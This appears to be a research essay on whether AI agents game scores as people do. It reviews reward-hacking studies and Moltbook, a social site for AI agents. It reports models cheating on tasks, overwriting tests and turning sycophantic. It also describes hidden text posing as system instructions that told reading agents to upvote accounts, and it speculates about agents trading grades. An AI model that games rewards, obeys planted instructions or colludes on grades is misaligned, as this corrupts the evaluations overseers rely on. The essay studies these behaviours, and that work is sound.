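Differences between models count against the claim that rewards matter more than who receives them. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models the same puzzles and the same reward, and only two learned to cheat from the reward alone. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on tasks where other models often did. The reward structure is a good guide to which exploits would be rewarded, but a much weaker one to whether a particular model will use them.

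### Learning from accounts of gaming

The human record directly affects language models, because they learn from human text. That text includes complaints about vote rings, guidelines against padding an edit count, and forum posts by people explaining how they climbed a leaderboard. A model may therefore have learned a trick before a grader first scores its output, which would make the model more likely to try the trick early in training.

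A language model may game a score the way people do because its rewards are like theirs or because it is imitating them. The boat that circled in a lagoon and the simulated bicycle that rode in circles had no human text to copy, so rewards alone can produce farming.

There is some evidence that training on descriptions of gaming also affects what models do. In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Models trained on documents in which Claude often reward hacks became more sycophantic and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Further standard training removed the worst of this behaviour. But the documents were about AI models, not people collecting badges. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one without any accounts of people gaming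 scores, and compare how quickly they found the same exploits.

### A social network where agents earn karma

The closest thing to a test of the whole argument is Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post and comment in topic communities and vote on each other's contributions. The votes add up to a score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the home page shows a karma leaderboard. Agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps them active on their owners' computers. At regular intervals, each agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it.

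The largest study, *Form Without Function*, covers 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It found almost no correlation between a post's upvotes and its length (0.06) or whether it contained a link (0.02). The study concludes that votes carry no signal about quality. That goes a little too far, since a long post with a link isn't necessarily a good one. Also, more than half of posts got no upvotes while one got 7,858, and an ordinary correlation could miss a real relationship in data that uneven.

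In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that votes did vary with content in one respect. Posts that followed the site's own suggestions, such as describing how an agent had helped its owner, read more naturally than other posts and averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. However, stories about owners were several times more common in the first few days, when posts of all kinds attracted more attention, so timing may explain part of the gap.

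Agents on Moltbook rarely downvoted. Downvotes made up 0.6 percent of votes on posts, compared with 10 to 20 percent on Reddit, and agents cast only 1,084 of them on all 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that published the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Downvotes would therefore have done very little to stop anyone from gaming karma.

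### Limits and advice

Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times during the study, which allowed the researchers to compare behaviour before and after.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, with a 20-second wait between them | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
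| 8 February | Limit of 3 posts and 20 comments on an account's first day | First-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post appears, but can follow others more freely | Posts rose by 160% and the share of spam nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist, including "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | Posts fell by 48% |

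*Form Without Function* concludes that hard constraints change behaviour at once and that agents ignore soft guidance. For example, the site had always encouraged agents to upvote good posts, with little result. When the new checklist made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly over the same days.

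Some of the larger effects are also doubtful. After 8 February, new accounts averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, more than the limit of 3 should have allowed. Their other activity, mostly comments, fell from about 29 actions to 0.4, and a limit of 20 comments can't explain that drop by itself. Nearly three times as many new accounts arrived in the second period, and many may have come only to post in bulk.

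The instruction about cryptocurrency has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 percent, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. All other posts must therefore have fallen by about 79 percent, so the instruction probably had little to do with the drop in cryptocurrency posts.

The distinction between hard and soft rules doesn't hold up well either. The hard limit on comments had no visible effect, while the number of posts halved with only a sentence in a file telling agents not to post out of habit. A better reading is that agents tend to carry out the steps on their checklist and neglect advice they find elsewhere. A person who joins a site for the points instead looks for whatever earns them, including things that no instruction mentions.

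### The reward that people did farm

Moltbook agents could also earn a reward unrelated to votes, by publishing posts in a fixed format to claim units of a cryptocurrency token. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that these posts made up 57 percent of about a million posts from the site's first month. On 9 February there were 356,389 of them, or 96 percent of the day's posts.

This is farming on a huge scale. Each post took almost no effort, claimed more tokens, and added nothing for readers. The agents' owners were the likely beneficiaries, since they could hope to sell the tokens. Moltbook later deleted tens of thousands of posts, mostly of this kind, but Chen and colleagues found that activity didn't recover. The average number of comments on the remaining posts fell from 31.7 to 8.3 to 1.7 over three weeks.

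People also gamed ratings on the ERC-8004 registries, where a good rating can bring an agent paying customers. Besides the groups of linked reviewers, Xiong and colleagues found some reviewers who rated the same agent repeatedly, which gave them more influence over its average. In both places, rewards that people could turn into money attracted gaming, and people used agents to do it. This fits the argument from rewards, but it is evidence about people rather than agents.

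### Signs of karma-seeking

Two studies tested whether agents respond to karma itself, with conflicting results. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and picked out the best-scoring and worst-scoring 30 percent of each batch. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the best and further from the worst. To estimate the movement expected by chance, they repeated the analysis with the scores randomly shuffled. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on zero. Comparing the posts' wording instead of their meaning gave the same result.

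This is good evidence that agents didn't learn to write what other agents upvoted, but it doesn't show whether any agent tried to gain karma just by posting more often. Also, if votes were mostly noise, an agent's three highest-scoring posts might have had little in common, so even an agent that wanted karma would have had little to copy.

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They identified each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share was about 60 percent for agents with the most karma and about 35 percent for those with little.

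Much of that pattern would appear if votes had no effect. Suppose an agent has $n$ posts and any of them is equally likely to be the most upvoted. On average, the share that comes afterwards is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

or 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 49.5 percent for one with 100. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so a low share is normal for them. A share of 60 percent means that the most upvoted post tended to come early. It probably would anyway, because older posts have had longer to collect votes and the site was busiest at the start. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, similarly found that early accounts had far more upvotes, before correcting for how long they had been on the site.

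Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the personas in their profiles. For 71 percent of the 9,214 agents they tested, posts matched the persona less closely after the agent's most upvoted post than before it. But among agents active for at least seven days, the average match between personas and posts or comments declined steadily over the first week, so some of the drop may come with time on the site rather than from votes. An agent that started claiming tokens in February would also show a sharp drop, because those posts don't resemble any agent's persona. Repeating the test with each agent's history split at a randomly chosen post would show how much of the drift is related to votes.

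10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) grouped 4,943 posts, each with more than 50 comments, into topics. Karma was the second-largest topic, with 198 posts, but these were mostly criticisms of the karma system and leaderboard. An agent can complain about karma, as people on Reddit often do, without trying to gain any.

The most obvious attempts to gain karma came from two accounts that 10a Labs thinks one person probably controlled. On 31 January they published 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them within a single minute. They also published 1,884 other posts with hidden text that imitated system instructions and told any agent reading it to upvote and follow the accounts. A human vote ring has to offer its members something in return, but an agent that obeyed the hidden text would upvote without being offered anything. 10a Labs didn't measure how many agents obeyed it.

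Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of karma. Their small study, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, examined 3,050 posts and found that agents with more karma had more followers (a correlation of 0.43), which they interpret as trust. *Form Without Function* found a correlation of 0.001 in a much larger sample. Even a correlation of 0.43 would not show that agents were trying to gain karma or followers.

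### Who was posting

It is hard to tell how much of Moltbook's activity came from agents. Owners write the files that define an agent's personality and posting rules, and a security flaw in the early weeks let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* tried to separate autonomous posting from human-prompted posting by measuring how regularly each account posted, assuming that an agent on a timer would post at regular intervals and one prompted by a person would not. For each account, it divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, it classed 15.3 percent as autonomous, with a ratio below 0.5, and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with a ratio above 1.

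These figures probably understate how many agents were acting alone. An agent that wakes on a timer but posts at random, on only one waking in five, has a ratio of about 0.9, which puts it in the unclear middle group. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours at the start of February. If the outage counts as a gap between posts, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would have a ratio of about 1.5 over 20 posts, which would put it in the human-influenced group. *Form Without Function* found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts were irregular, but they typically acted again within four minutes, which suggests software running in bursts.

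People clearly ran some of the largest operations, though. *The Moltbook Illusion* found four accounts that wrote 32 percent of all comments in its data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The study attributes the accounts to one person running a script.

The two studies also disagree about how many people were behind the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites security researchers who traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts. *Form Without Function* examined the X accounts linked to 106,916 agents, found that almost every account had just one agent, and concluded there were no bot farms. But 71 percent of those X accounts had no picture or biography, so one person could easily have made many of them.

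### Karma was not their training reward

The most serious objection to using Moltbook as a test is that nobody trained these agents on karma, and the site's checklist didn't tell them to collect votes. An agent could respond to karma only by reading its score and treating a higher one as a goal.

The objection is correct. Karma motivates people because many of them like approval and status, but on the best available evidence, showing karma to agents on Moltbook didn't motivate them. This is evidence against expecting agents to chase points simply because people do. It isn't evidence against the argument from rewards, because karma didn't reward these agents.

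An agent can pursue a score it never trained on if someone tells it to raise that score. Vaid's agents cheated much more often after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. A better experiment on Moltbook would randomly assign some agents the goal of gaining karma and give the rest the same instructions without that goal. Researchers could then see whether the first group turned to low-effort posts, vote rings or hidden instructions. They could also train agents on the votes, as El and Zou did with a simulated audience, and compare the results.

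### Six predictions

The argument is useful only if it makes predictions that could be wrong. The table lists six, some from cruder versions of the argument that leave out the differences between people and agents.

| Prediction | It fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If a loop earns as much as the intended task and is easier to find, training produces the loop | Most such runs end with the agent doing the task | Borne out |
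| Agents cheat more when honest work gets harder and the exploits stay the same | Most models cheat no more than before | Borne out |
| Agents that can see their karma start to write more like their best-scoring posts | Their posts move no closer than with shuffled scores | Contradicted |
| Models that train on the same tasks and rewards end up cheating at similar rates | The highest rate is more than twice the lowest | Contradicted |
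| An agent that trains with a cost for each action and a single bonus for the 100th speeds up before the bonus and slows down afterwards | The change is no bigger than in a simulated agent with constant habits | Untested |
| Agents that train on the grades they receive from one another learn to trade high grades | Partners grade each other no higher than outsiders grade the same work | Untested |

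The prediction about loops rests on a few cases, including the boat, the bicycle and the Qwen models that stepped back and forth over one tile. Researchers are more likely to write about an agent that loops than about one that finishes the race, so these cases can't show how often the prediction fails. The prediction about difficulty has stronger support, because exploit rates rose for all 13 models Thaman tested. But both results were known before anyone wrote these predictions down, so they are weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

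Models cheat at very different rates on Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, contrary to the prediction that their rates would be similar. The puzzles are a fairer test of that prediction than benchmarks such as CheatBench, which compare models trained on different rewards.

The prediction about trading grades matters more to developers than the other untested one, because a vote ring would corrupt the reward itself. This prediction would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could train two sets of agents to grade one another's work, one with fixed partners and one with new partners every round, and have an outside grader score the same work. If only the agents with fixed partners came to inflate each other's grades, they would have learned to form a vote ring.
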